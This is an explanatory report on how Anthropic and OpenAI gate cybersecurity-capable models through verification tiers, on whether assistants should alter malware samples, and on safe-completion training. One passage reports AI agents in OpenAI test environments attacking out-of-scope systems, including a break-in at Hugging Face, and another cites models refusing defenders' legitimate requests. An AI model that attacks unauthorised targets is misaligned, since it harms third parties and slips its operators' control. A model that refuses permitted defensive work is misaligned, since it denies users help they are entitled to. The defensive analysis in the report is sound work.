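Anthropic has Claude take into account instructions from three "principals": Anthropic itself, operators and users. An operator can give its users more freedom than they have by default, but not more than the operator has. If a security company's instructions state that all users belong to its detection team, Claude can reasonably give this more weight than the same statement from a user. The company may control who can log in, and it could lose its product by letting attackers use it.

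However, becoming an operator can be as simple as paying for access to the model and writing some instructions. An attacker who does this is both operator and user, so both statements come from the same person. An operator's statement is therefore only as reliable as the provider's knowledge of the operator. It also describes a whole group of users, so even if it is true, it doesn't show that anyone approved a particular test.

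Nor can an operator remove limits that the provider reserves for itself, such as OpenAI's hard rules or Anthropic's classifiers.

### What the provider has checked

A provider can ask for a passport, look up a company's registration and contact details, and demand evidence that a team does security work. It can also require secure logins and monitor an account for months. These checks can show which person or organisation holds the account and can be held responsible for its use, but not why the account holder wants a given malware sample altered, whether the owner of the systems being tested has agreed to the test, or whether the account holder is the person typing.

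Even imperfect checks can greatly reduce the share of attackers among requesters. Suppose that 1% of applicants for verified access are attackers, and that the provider admits 90% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers. Attackers then make up about 0.06% of those admitted. Under the expected-value test, declining a request from this group is better only if the harm from helping an attacker is more than about 1,800 times the benefit from helping a defender. Without the check, the threshold is 99 times.

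These invented numbers slightly overstate the benefit of verification. The attackers who pass are likely to be the better organised ones, and they get a model with weaker safeguards, so each could do more harm. But the harm per attacker would have to rise about eighteenfold to cancel out the improvement.

A user who writes "my company has verified access" is only making another claim. The provider applies the relaxed safeguards to the account, so the assistant doesn't need to rely on the user's word.

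### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic first offered its strongest cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) that 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to secure important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. A separate Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted professionals and gave them all the same level of access.

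Anthropic replaced that single level with three tiers on 6 October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest tier. The table shows the programme's rules as of December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, adversary emulation, developing offensive tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
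| Intended users | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

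The tiers cover Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, the public version of Anthropic's strongest model. If Fable blocks a tester's request, the tester therefore has to get verified and switch to another model.

Applicants for Defense Access must prove their identity and describe their work. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Organisations must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. From 15 December 2026, this authentication must resist phishing, and long-lived access keys will no longer be allowed.

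Anthropic asks for much more before it grants Red Team Access. An in-house team has to document its employer's security programme, name its leader and give its approximate size. It must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. An established testing firm can instead show a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can qualify with at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and evidence of recent client work.

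Organisations in this tier must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Applicants for it must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access and show that they are authorised to test critical systems. Anthropic reviews each of these applications in depth with the US government.

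Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that others cannot use it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent. The usage policy still applies in full, and even approved users may get some mistaken refusals.

Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data to check for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Some defenders will dislike retention, since confidentiality is one reason security teams already run models on their own machines.

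Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A consultancy that tests its clients' defences needs a second approval for each service it offers. In a managed service, the consultancy's staff operate the model and review the results, and the client gets only the finished work.

### OpenAI's route to Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI began with a pilot in February 2026. The company said in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that verification would reduce friction for defenders, but malware creation and deployment remained prohibited for everyone.

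By May, OpenAI had three levels of access, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Unverified users got standard safeguards. Verified defenders got more precise safeguards that allowed detection engineering and malware analysis. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised red teaming and penetration testing. Members had to work on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test, and they could not resell access or pass it on to customers.

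Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was launching a partner programme for security vendors that wanted to use its models in their customers' products and services. In August, the company reorganised access into two tiers, which it described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

- **Daybreak Blue** gives verified defenders a general-purpose model, at first GPT-5.6 Sol, without the separate safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, including malware analysis and incident response.
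- **Daybreak Red** gives access to models that OpenAI has trained for cybersecurity, at first GPT-5.6-Cyber. It covers authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing.

Blue removes the external screening but leaves the model's training in place, so GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses nearly all advanced offensive requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completes most of them. Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. OpenAI controls access through identity verification, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal attestations. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key to log in.

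GPT-6 Astra made it more important to check whether a requester is a defender. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed the model after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) reported that OpenAI released it in September. The model has a "Critical" cybersecurity rating, the highest in OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities.

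Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes the arrangements that followed in November. OpenAI was extending early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, and it has the same Critical rating. It went first to selected customers in Daybreak Red, and the rest of the tier was due to get it over the following weeks. By default, OpenAI accepts requests through its programming interface only from approved networks.

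It is less clear what verified users can do with GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had switched the safeguards off, so the result explains why OpenAI would want to check users before relaxing the safeguards, but it doesn't show which users qualify.

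### Where does a malware variant fit?

Explaining why a detection rule is brittle and producing harmless test data belong in the lower tiers. Anthropic lists detection engineering under Defense Access, and OpenAI's May rules put it in the middle level. Many of these requests should need no verification. But Anthropic warned in October that the classifiers on its generally available models may interrupt malware analysis, so an engineer who works with real samples has a reason to apply for access.

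A request to alter a working sample is harder to classify. Its purpose, detection engineering, suggests Defense Access, but its product, a working malicious program, suggests Red Team Access. Red Team Access is more convincing because, if a defensive purpose were enough, anyone in the lower tier could ask for almost any attack tool by saying it would test a detection rule. A team that alters a known group's malware to imitate the group's next attack is also doing adversary emulation, which Anthropic puts in the higher tier.

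Even with Red Team Access, a verified red team still can't have a malware sample altered if Anthropic has kept its earlier rule. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 classed modifying malware and defence evasion as prohibited uses, separately from red teaming. Cycode, a security vendor that joined the earlier single-level programme, said the blocks on prohibited uses could not be adjusted.

The October rules give some reason to think that it hasn't. Neither malware nor defence evasion appears among the activities prohibited in every tier, and adversary emulation would have limited use if the model could never help a team avoid detection. But Anthropic presents that list as examples, so an omission proves little. A variant of data-wiping malware or ransomware would also come close to two of the listed prohibitions, even if the tester never used it against anyone.

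OpenAI's rules leave a similar gap. In February it prohibited creating malware even for trusted users. In May its list of still-blocked activities included stealth and malware deployment, but not malware creation. In one of OpenAI's August examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber agrees to write a program that extracts protected browser data, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses even under Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Red therefore covers some tools that a thief could use directly, so it is the most likely to allow a request for a single altered sample. Repeatedly altering a sample until a named product misses it is less likely to be allowed, because OpenAI still blocked stealth in May.

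Neither company has clearly stated in public whether a verified tester may use its assistant to make a malware variant. A team that wants to do this should describe the work explicitly in its application and ask for a written answer, since approval for "red teaming" would not make clear whether it is allowed.

### Small teams and independent researchers

Verification favours organisations that already have certificates, managed devices and staff to fill in forms. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that verification protects companies with large compliance budgets, but not the volunteers who maintain the open-source software that those companies' products depend on. In O'Shei's view, restricted access delays the time when everyone will have to withstand attackers with equivalent models.

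The providers have answered partly by lowering the barriers. Anthropic lets individuals apply for Defense Access, and OpenAI accepts them in both Daybreak tiers. They have also offered money and free services:

- OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits.
- Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software.
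- Anthropic (2026) launched free, regular security scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help defend critical infrastructure.

These offers address much of O'Shei's objection, which is mainly about finding and fixing vulnerabilities. They are less useful to an independent detection engineer who needs an altered sample, because free scans don't test detection rules and Anthropic does not admit individuals to Red Team Access. Lone engineers are also the least likely to have a secure laboratory, so excluding them is easier to defend for malware variants than for most other work.

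OpenAI and Anthropic also let smaller organisations benefit through an approved partner. In OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps access to the model and agrees the limits of each engagement with the customer. Anthropic reasons that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model, while someone who can get only a software patch or a security alert has less opportunity to do so.

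That reasoning needs adjusting for malware mutation, because the finished variant is itself dangerous. A partner that hands it over passes on most of the risk. The partner can avoid this by keeping the variant, running the test and reporting which rules failed, which still tells the customer what it needs to know. The drawback is cost, because a small company has to hire the partner and repeat the test after repairing its rules.

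### Stolen and resold access

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because the assistant's safeguards are weaker for it. Attackers already seek stolen access to leading models, and an insider could sell access or share a login. The providers' technical requirements mostly address this risk. Phishing-resistant logins and hardware keys make a stolen password useless on its own, and limiting access to approved networks makes stolen credentials harder to use elsewhere. Both companies also prohibit members from serving outsiders without permission.

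Anthropic also lets Red Team and Specialized members add only people from the team named in the application. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies. None of this stops an approved employee from requesting a variant and taking it outside the organisation. Monitoring may catch the employee later, but banning the account doesn't recover the malware. A provider therefore has more need to prevent misuse when the output is a working program than when it is an explanation.

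### Who decides?

The companies that build the models also choose who may use them with fewer restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm that is refused access may have to compete against firms that have it. The Next Web observed that OpenAI's safety framework governs how capable a model may be, but not who gets access to it.

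Anthropic has since begun publishing the evidence it requires and several grounds for rejecting an organisation. These include being unable to verify the organisation, a risk that someone could divert or compel its access, and work mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, and one who qualifies only for a lower tier than requested gets that tier in the meantime.

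Applicants still depend on the company's judgement. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. One criterion in OpenAI's June rules was an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which is vague enough to favour well-known firms. Published criteria let a rejected applicant see what to improve, but no independent body reviews whether the company applied them fairly. In its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects, but it did not propose handing over decisions about access.

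### Authorised people who exceed their scope

A qualified red team can test a system that its client never agreed to include, or reuse a variant made for one client against another. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse covers dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization", and Anthropic's condition that someone approve each test in advance serves a similar purpose. Both rules give the provider grounds to remove a member. But Anthropic cannot check each approval from an organisation's confirmation that it gets them, so it still relies on a statement, though one from an identified organisation with something to lose.

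The model can also attack unauthorised targets when the people using it mean no harm. According to Riley, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own test environments and pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within authorised targets and tested it on difficult tasks with deliberately vulnerable services nearby. Without deployment safety instructions, it attacked something out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. OpenAI observed no violations when the model was given those instructions.

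OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the scope as set by researchers. The training therefore helps an honest team whose agent might move onto another system, but it doesn't protect against a team that lists someone else's system as its own. For a malware variant, there may be no target to list, because the model can finish its work before anyone decides where the program will run.

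## What can an assistant offer instead of a new variant?

Someone who asks for a new variant usually wants to learn something about a product or a rule, and may be able to learn it without new malware. An assistant can ask what the test is for, or infer it from the request, and then suggest another method. Most detection tests are meant to answer one of five questions.

| What the tester wants to know | Safer method | What the tester has to handle |
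|---|---|---|
| Is the product running at all? | Test files and feature checks | Harmless files |
| Does the rule fire on the behaviour? | Public attack simulations | Real attack commands on a test machine |
| Does the rule catch related malware? | Variants that others have already collected | A list of matches, or existing malware |
| Is the rule's logic correct? | Recorded or invented logs | Text records |
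| How easily could an attacker avoid the rule? | Robustness scoring | The rule itself |

### Is the product running at all?

People were asking for real viruses to test detection long before AI assistants existed. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, a page by the European antivirus research institute EICAR with text dating from 2006, advises researchers that they can send strongly encrypted samples to colleagues they know and trust, but should politely decline requests from strangers. Many requests come from ordinary users who only want to check that they have set up their antivirus software properly or to rehearse an incident. EICAR recommends giving these people a harmless test file.

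The EICAR test file is 68 characters of plain text that also run as a tiny program, which prints a message identifying the file. Antivirus companies agreed that their products would react to it as if it were a virus. EICAR says that using a real virus to test antivirus software is like setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector. According to AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), the file's creators used only keyboard characters so that a helpdesk operator could read it out over the telephone.

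AMTSO also offers free checks for other parts of a product. Virus Bulletin's *AMTSO unveils product setup check tools* (2013) lists checks for downloads, phishing pages, potentially unwanted software and the connection to the vendor's servers. In AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware*, opening a web page starts a download of the EICAR file. If the file arrives, either the product is set up wrongly or it doesn't follow industry practice.

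A product that passes these checks is active, but it could still miss every real virus. Failing the EICAR check is not conclusive either, because vendors don't have to detect the file. AMTSO also warns against altering the file to see whether a product still reacts. The altered file isn't malicious and is no longer the file vendors agreed to detect, so ignoring it is not an error. A tester therefore can't use it as a safe stand-in for a malware variant.

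The file needs little special handling. The tester should warn whoever monitors the alerts, and may have trouble deleting the file because the product has quarantined it.

### Does the rule fire on the behaviour?

Atomic Red Team, a free library from the security company Red Canary, contains small tests that each carry out one attacker technique from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The tester picks a test for the behaviour the rule should detect, runs its commands on a test machine, notes what the security product recorded, and then runs the clean-up commands. This checks every step from the action to the alert, so it can reveal missing logs as well as a faulty rule.

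Teams can repeat such tests automatically whenever somebody edits a rule. The security company SCYTHE offers 140 rules paired with Atomic Red Team tests, and a rule passes only if it fires when its test carries out the technique. An assistant can find the relevant test for a single rule and explain what the logs should contain after the test runs.

A missing alert does not always mean the rule is faulty. Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team FAQ* (2025) explains that the company often designs its detectors to look for surrounding signs of an attack, to avoid false alarms from administrators' normal work. A technique run in isolation may therefore not trigger them.

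An alert can be misleading too. Atomic Red Team's *FAQs* warn that vendors could write weak rules that recognise the tests themselves, for example by alerting on anything in the library's default folder. According to AMTSO, Spycar lost most of its value as a test once vendors had written signatures for its programs. Atomic Red Team recommends changing the tests' inputs so that a rule cannot pass by recognising familiar details. This gives the tester some of the variety they wanted from an altered sample.

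Real attacks combine several techniques, and a team can imitate them with Caldera, a free platform that MITRE developed. The team builds a profile of an attacker, and Caldera runs that attacker's behaviour across a network automatically. The project joined the Apache Software Foundation's incubator in December 2025, according to the foundation's *Apache Caldera (Incubating)* (2025). The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020) supplies 11 ready-made full plans, which imitate named groups from the break-in to the theft of data, and 12 micro plans, which each cover a few related techniques. The centre designed the micro plans so that organisations without a red team could use them too.

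These simulations can show that a rule does not depend on the details of one attack. Elastic (2025), a company that sells security software, reports that its rule for detecting an attack on Linux printing software caught all 33 of the company's own attempts. That is good evidence that the rule is fairly general, although the company made both the rule and the attempts and could have overlooked the same possibility in both.

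A simulation can't show whether a product would recognise a particular malicious file or a changed version of it. It also carries risk, because the tests run real attack commands and some of them change the machine. Atomic Red Team's *Getting started* tells testers to get the owner's permission and to use a machine set up like the ones they want to protect. Caldera needs more care because its server sends commands to software on the tested machines. The team should restrict who can use that server and remove the software afterwards.

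### Does the rule catch related malware?

A team that wants to know whether its rule catches changed versions of a sample can often test it on versions attackers have already made. These belong to the same malware family, a group of programs with a common origin.

VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files, lets subscribers search its collection with rules about file content. VirusTotal's *Retrohunt* describes a search of more than 500 million files from the past 12 months, which takes two to three hours. Standard users can search only the past three months. VirusTotal also keeps about a million files known to be harmless, so a tester can check for false alarms in under a minute. The tester gets a list of matching files without having to download malware.

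A list of matches doesn't show which family members the rule missed. To count those, the tester needs a collection of files already identified by family. Malpedia, run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, provides labelled reference samples of malware families and their versions. The 2018 paper that introduced Malpedia described 1,792 samples from 607 families. It also found that many different-looking files contain the same underlying program, so a small, well-chosen collection can represent a much larger one.

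AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016) advises testers to check that each sample still works in the test environment. Scanning it with several antivirus products isn't enough, because products sometimes detect broken files and copy one another's mistakes. AMTSO also warns that a few dozen samples rarely support a statistical conclusion unless they make up most of a small population. This limits testing for many malware families, since a team may find only 20 or 30 distinct working versions.

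Researchers have even collected malware that got past security products. *EMBER2024* (2025) introduced a data set of more than 3.2 million malicious and benign files. It includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that at first evaded every antivirus product on VirusTotal. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the detection model released with the data had a false-alarm rate of 1% and caught 94.48% of malicious files in the ordinary test set, but did much worse on the challenge set.

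A developer can use a data set of labels and measurements from malware that has evaded detection to test a learned detector without creating more such malware. The data can't be run as malware, so it is safe to share, but it is useless for testing a rule that needs the original file.

Testing a behavioural rule on collected variants is riskier because somebody has to run them. Running them requires an isolated laboratory, and a team without one should leave the job to a testing company. The assistant can still help by planning the test and reading the logs.

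### Is the rule's logic correct?

A unit test is a small automatic check that a piece of code does what its author intended. A unit test for a detection rule gives the rule a log record and checks whether the rule fires. The team needs records that should trigger the rule and records that should not, and an assistant can write both. The tests catch simple mistakes such as a misspelt field name or an exception that covers too much.

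Records from a real run are more realistic, and some companies publish them. Splunk's *Atomic Red Team* describes logs recorded in November 2020 from five tests of changes to file permissions. It notes that three tests succeeded and the results of the other two were unclear. A rule that finds nothing for those two may be correct, because the behaviour may never have happened, so a tester should check what a recording contains before counting a miss against the rule.

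Teams can also generate artificial logs. Cisco Talos has released a free tool for this, and Tech Jack Solutions says defenders can use it to test a rule without running a live attack or exporting their own logs. Artificial logs are less useful for estimating false alarms because real offices produce odd events that nobody thinks to include. To estimate false alarms, a team can run the rule on its own past logs, which Google's security product supports.

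A rule can pass every unit test and still never fire if the invented test records contain something that the real logs don't. SANS describes an analyst who searched for file hashes in the logs of a web proxy, a server that passes on employees' web traffic. Those logs do not contain hashes, so the search could not have found anything. A unit test with an invented hash field would have hidden the mistake. An assistant should therefore ask for the format of a real record before inventing test records.

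Test records can't infect a computer, but the team should label them so that nobody mistakes them for evidence of a real intrusion. The team should also remove passwords and personal data from real logs before giving the logs to an assistant.

### How easily could an attacker avoid the rule?

This is often what people really want to know when they ask for a variant, and the rule's text may be enough to answer it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Overview* describes a method for scoring how hard a rule is to evade. The scorer takes each thing the rule looks for and places it on a grid. The rows represent how costly that thing is for an attacker to change. There are five levels:

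1. values that an attacker can change at almost no cost, such as a file's hash;
2. features of a tool that the attacker brings along;
3. features of tools already present on the system;
4. steps that some ways of carrying out the technique require;
5. steps that every way of carrying it out requires.

The columns rank data sources by how hard they are for an attacker to tamper with. For records from a computer, the columns run from an application's own logs to records from the core of the operating system. A team can improve a rule by moving it to a higher row or to a more reliable source.

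Exceptions to a detection rule can undo the improvement. Adams and colleagues recommend basing them on details that an attacker would struggle to change, because an attacker who can imitate an exception can use it to avoid detection. An assistant that reviews a rule should therefore check what the rule excludes as well as what it matches.

In September 2026 the centre added a calculator that scores rules automatically. Feffer explains that it reads rules in Sigma, a public format for log detection rules, and calculates their robustness, precision and how many known methods of carrying out a technique they detect. It depends on a catalogue of those methods, which the centre built from ATT&CK and Atomic Red Team with a language model's help.

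Such a score is a structured judgement of how hard an attacker would have to work, made without observing an attacker try. The catalogue also contains only known methods. Because it draws on Atomic Red Team, a team that uses both the calculator and Atomic Red Team's tests gets less independent confirmation than it might think. Both checks will miss any method that neither source includes.

Scoring involves no malware, but the results list the weak points in a company's defences. The team should protect them accordingly.

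### OpenAI's example of a partial answer

In May 2026, OpenAI published an example of how to decline a risky request and still help. A user asks GPT-5.5 to write and document a program that exploits a known flaw in React Server Components, a widely used web technology. If the user is unverified, the system may block the request and suggest rephrasing it or applying for verified access. The model may instead give a safe completion, an answer that helps as much as safety allows.

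In that answer, the model first says it cannot write the exploit or give instructions for running code on someone else's server. It then offers alternatives, including a scanner for vulnerable versions, an automatic check of new software builds, log searches for signs of attack, detection rules, and a document explaining who is affected and how to fix the flaw.

The answer is short and clear about what the model will not do. It also offers to help find and repair vulnerable systems, which is probably what a defender wants. But it only lists the kinds of help available, so the user has to ask again for each one. The user hadn't said which systems they ran or what they wanted to check, so the model had little to work with. When somebody asks for a malware variant and supplies the rule they want to test, an assistant can do much of the useful work in its first reply.

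The example also shows that partial help can fail to meet the user's need. OpenAI presents the request as a way to check that a repair works. A version scanner shows whether the repaired software is installed, but not whether the attack now fails. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to run it against, which comes closer to testing the repair.

### A worked case

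Suppose a small company's security team finds a password stealer on an employee's laptop. The team writes a rule that fires if a file has the same hash as the sample, or if a program with the same name runs from the same folder. The team then asks an assistant to alter the sample to see whether the rule still catches it.

The assistant can predict most of the result by reading the rule. An altered file has a different hash, so the first condition will fail. The second will match only if the tester keeps the same name and folder. The test would therefore measure the tester's choice and reveal almost nothing about the rule. The hash, name and folder all belong to the lowest level of the robustness scale.

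The assistant declines to alter the sample, explains why, and writes a broader detection rule. A program that steals passwords from a browser has to open the file where the browser stores them, so the new rule fires when any program other than the browser opens that file. The company's backup software also opens it, so the assistant adds an exception for programs with a valid digital signature from the backup software's maker, since an exception based only on the program's name would be easier for an attacker to abuse.

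Next, the assistant asks for one real log entry, with names removed, to confirm that the company's computers record which programs open this file. It then writes harmless test events in the same format.

| Invented event | Should the rule fire? |
|---|---|
| An unknown program opens the password file | Yes |
| An unknown program with another name, in another folder, opens it | Yes |
| The browser opens its own password file | No |
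| The backup software opens it, with a valid signature | No |
| A program with the backup software's name but no valid signature opens it | Yes |

These events test whether the rule does what the assistant intended. To find out whether the rule catches real malware, the assistant suggests a test on existing variants. A testing company collects 40 versions of the password stealer, runs them in its laboratory and returns the logs. Suppose 30 still work and the rule fires on 24 of those, or 80%. If the team had counted the ten broken files as misses, it would have reported 60%.

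With only 30 samples, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, even if they were a random selection from the family. Collected samples are not really random, so the uncertainty is greater. The six misses are more useful than the percentage, because the team can study the logs from those runs to see how the malware reached the passwords and what the rule should look for instead.

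A team that can't pay for the laboratory test still gets the review, the new rule and the test events. It could also run an Atomic Red Team test for password theft on a spare machine. This isn't as good as a test on real variants, but the team would learn much more from it than from one altered file.

The case is easy because the rule is obviously weak and the team can read it. If the team already had a good behavioural rule, a review might find nothing to fix, and the team would have more reason to want an unfamiliar sample.

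### Which needs remain?

The hardest need to meet is measuring how well a product detects malware that nobody has seen, because the product's vendor may have already studied any sample in a public collection. Even the files in the EMBER2024 challenge set are no longer new, so a product that catches them today might have missed them on the day they appeared.

This is a smaller problem for a team's own rule, which the team can leave unchanged for a retrospective test, than for a commercial product that keeps consulting its vendor's servers. VirusTotal's *What's VT Hunting?* describes a service that runs such a test continuously. It applies a rule to each newly submitted file and notifies the user of matches. These files are new to the rule even if vendors have seen them.

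Vendors could do some of the testing. They know how their products work, and EICAR says they should test against real viruses in a secure laboratory before every release. But customers have reason to want a result from somebody else. Independent laboratories are better placed to provide one because, as AMTSO notes, established testers get privileged access to malware collections through contracts and professional trust. These laboratories can test a product on fresh samples within hours of finding them. If they need to make a variant, they can contain it and check that it works.

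Public simulations can't show whether a company would withstand a targeted attack, because security vendors already know them. Testing that requires a skilled red team, which needs verified access to get an AI model's help.

For devices that nobody has attacked yet, an assistant can still help the makers think through likely attacks and write harmless tests. If that is not enough, the makers and specialist researchers are the right people to build a sample, because they understand the device and can keep the sample away from other people's devices.

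## How can a model be trained to draw the line?

An assistant will offer harmless test data in place of a malware variant only if its developer has taught it to tell the two apart. Developers usually begin with a written policy. According to Linder and colleagues, they then use human and synthetic examples derived from the policy to train the model to refuse or flag malicious requests. Anthropic and OpenAI also train separate safeguard classifiers.

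### From written rule to labelled example

Anthropic has described one round of this process, though for biology instead of cybersecurity. It released Fable 5 with classifiers that redirected almost every biology question to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how Anthropic narrowed them. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data to match, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, so outsiders can't tell whether more of those now get through.

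With malware mutation, mistakes are most likely in labelling the training examples. The request "change this sample so we can check that our rule still catches it" is for detection engineering, which developers want to support, but fulfilling it produces new malware. A labeller who judges it by its purpose will mark it as benign. Judging by vocabulary can lead to the opposite mistake, such as marking "explain why our rule missed this sample" as harmful when it is only a request for analysis. Either mistake can spread if the developer uses the mislabelled example as a pattern for hundreds of synthetic ones.

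No developer has published its error rate at each step, so this is an inference. It fits Campbell and colleagues' finding that models refused defenders' requests because the requests broadly resembled harmful ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) also reports that OpenAI's automatic intent labeller, which reads only the prompt, marked some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

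Written rules can add to the confusion. Anthropic lists debugging as benign but debugging malware as prohibited, so a labeller has to check the attached file as well as the requested action.

A better label describes what the requester would end up with. The five-dimension framework works this way, since its labellers ignore the stated purpose. Linder and colleagues recommend having several people label each request and combining their answers. They also suggest recording whether the model only gives advice or carries out the action itself. This matters for an AI agent, which could alter a sample, run it and check for an alert in one task.

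### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Earlier safety training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending largely on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic device remotely. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one and refused the other, which sounded slightly more malicious.

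OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. This training judges the answer instead of the request. In its first stage, a model receives each request together with the relevant safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI trains the new model on the rest with the policy text removed, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The examples teach three kinds of response:

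- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it;
- a refusal with a short reason and alternatives, if the model can't safely fulfil any part of the request.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the training favours those with a higher reward. One grader gives each answer a safety score s between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious violations. Another gives a helpfulness score h on the same scale. The reward is

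r = h × s.

An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing the task or by offering another way to reach the user's goal. This score is multiplied by a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer scores zero overall and a flat refusal scores low. Training on refusals, by contrast, rewards a flat refusal whenever refusing is correct.

Invented scores show how this could work when someone asks for an altered malware sample:

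| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working variant | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A refusal with general security advice | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| A review of the rule and harmless test data | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Training would push the model towards the last answer only if the safety grader rates the variant as dangerous, so the labelling problem also applies to the grader. If the mention of a detection test led the grader to give the variant 0.8 for safety, the variant would earn a reward of 0.8 and the model would learn to write malware.

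OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. Troubleshooting counts as lowering it. Altering a sample again because the last version was caught is a form of troubleshooting, so the new policy suits that case well. If a user clearly states a harmful aim, the model should decline even to give general information it would otherwise provide.

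### Did safe-completion training work?

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They collected four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version answered dual-use prompts more safely and was about as safe as the other version on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, because the model offered cautions and alternatives instead of refusing outright.

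The difference was larger between two released models. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But these models also differ in design, training data and general ability, so safe-completion training may explain only part of the gain.

Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful on 53% of prompts and the refusal-trained model more helpful on 30%, with ties on the rest.

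GPT-5 Thinking's remaining mistakes were also milder than o3's. Among its unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

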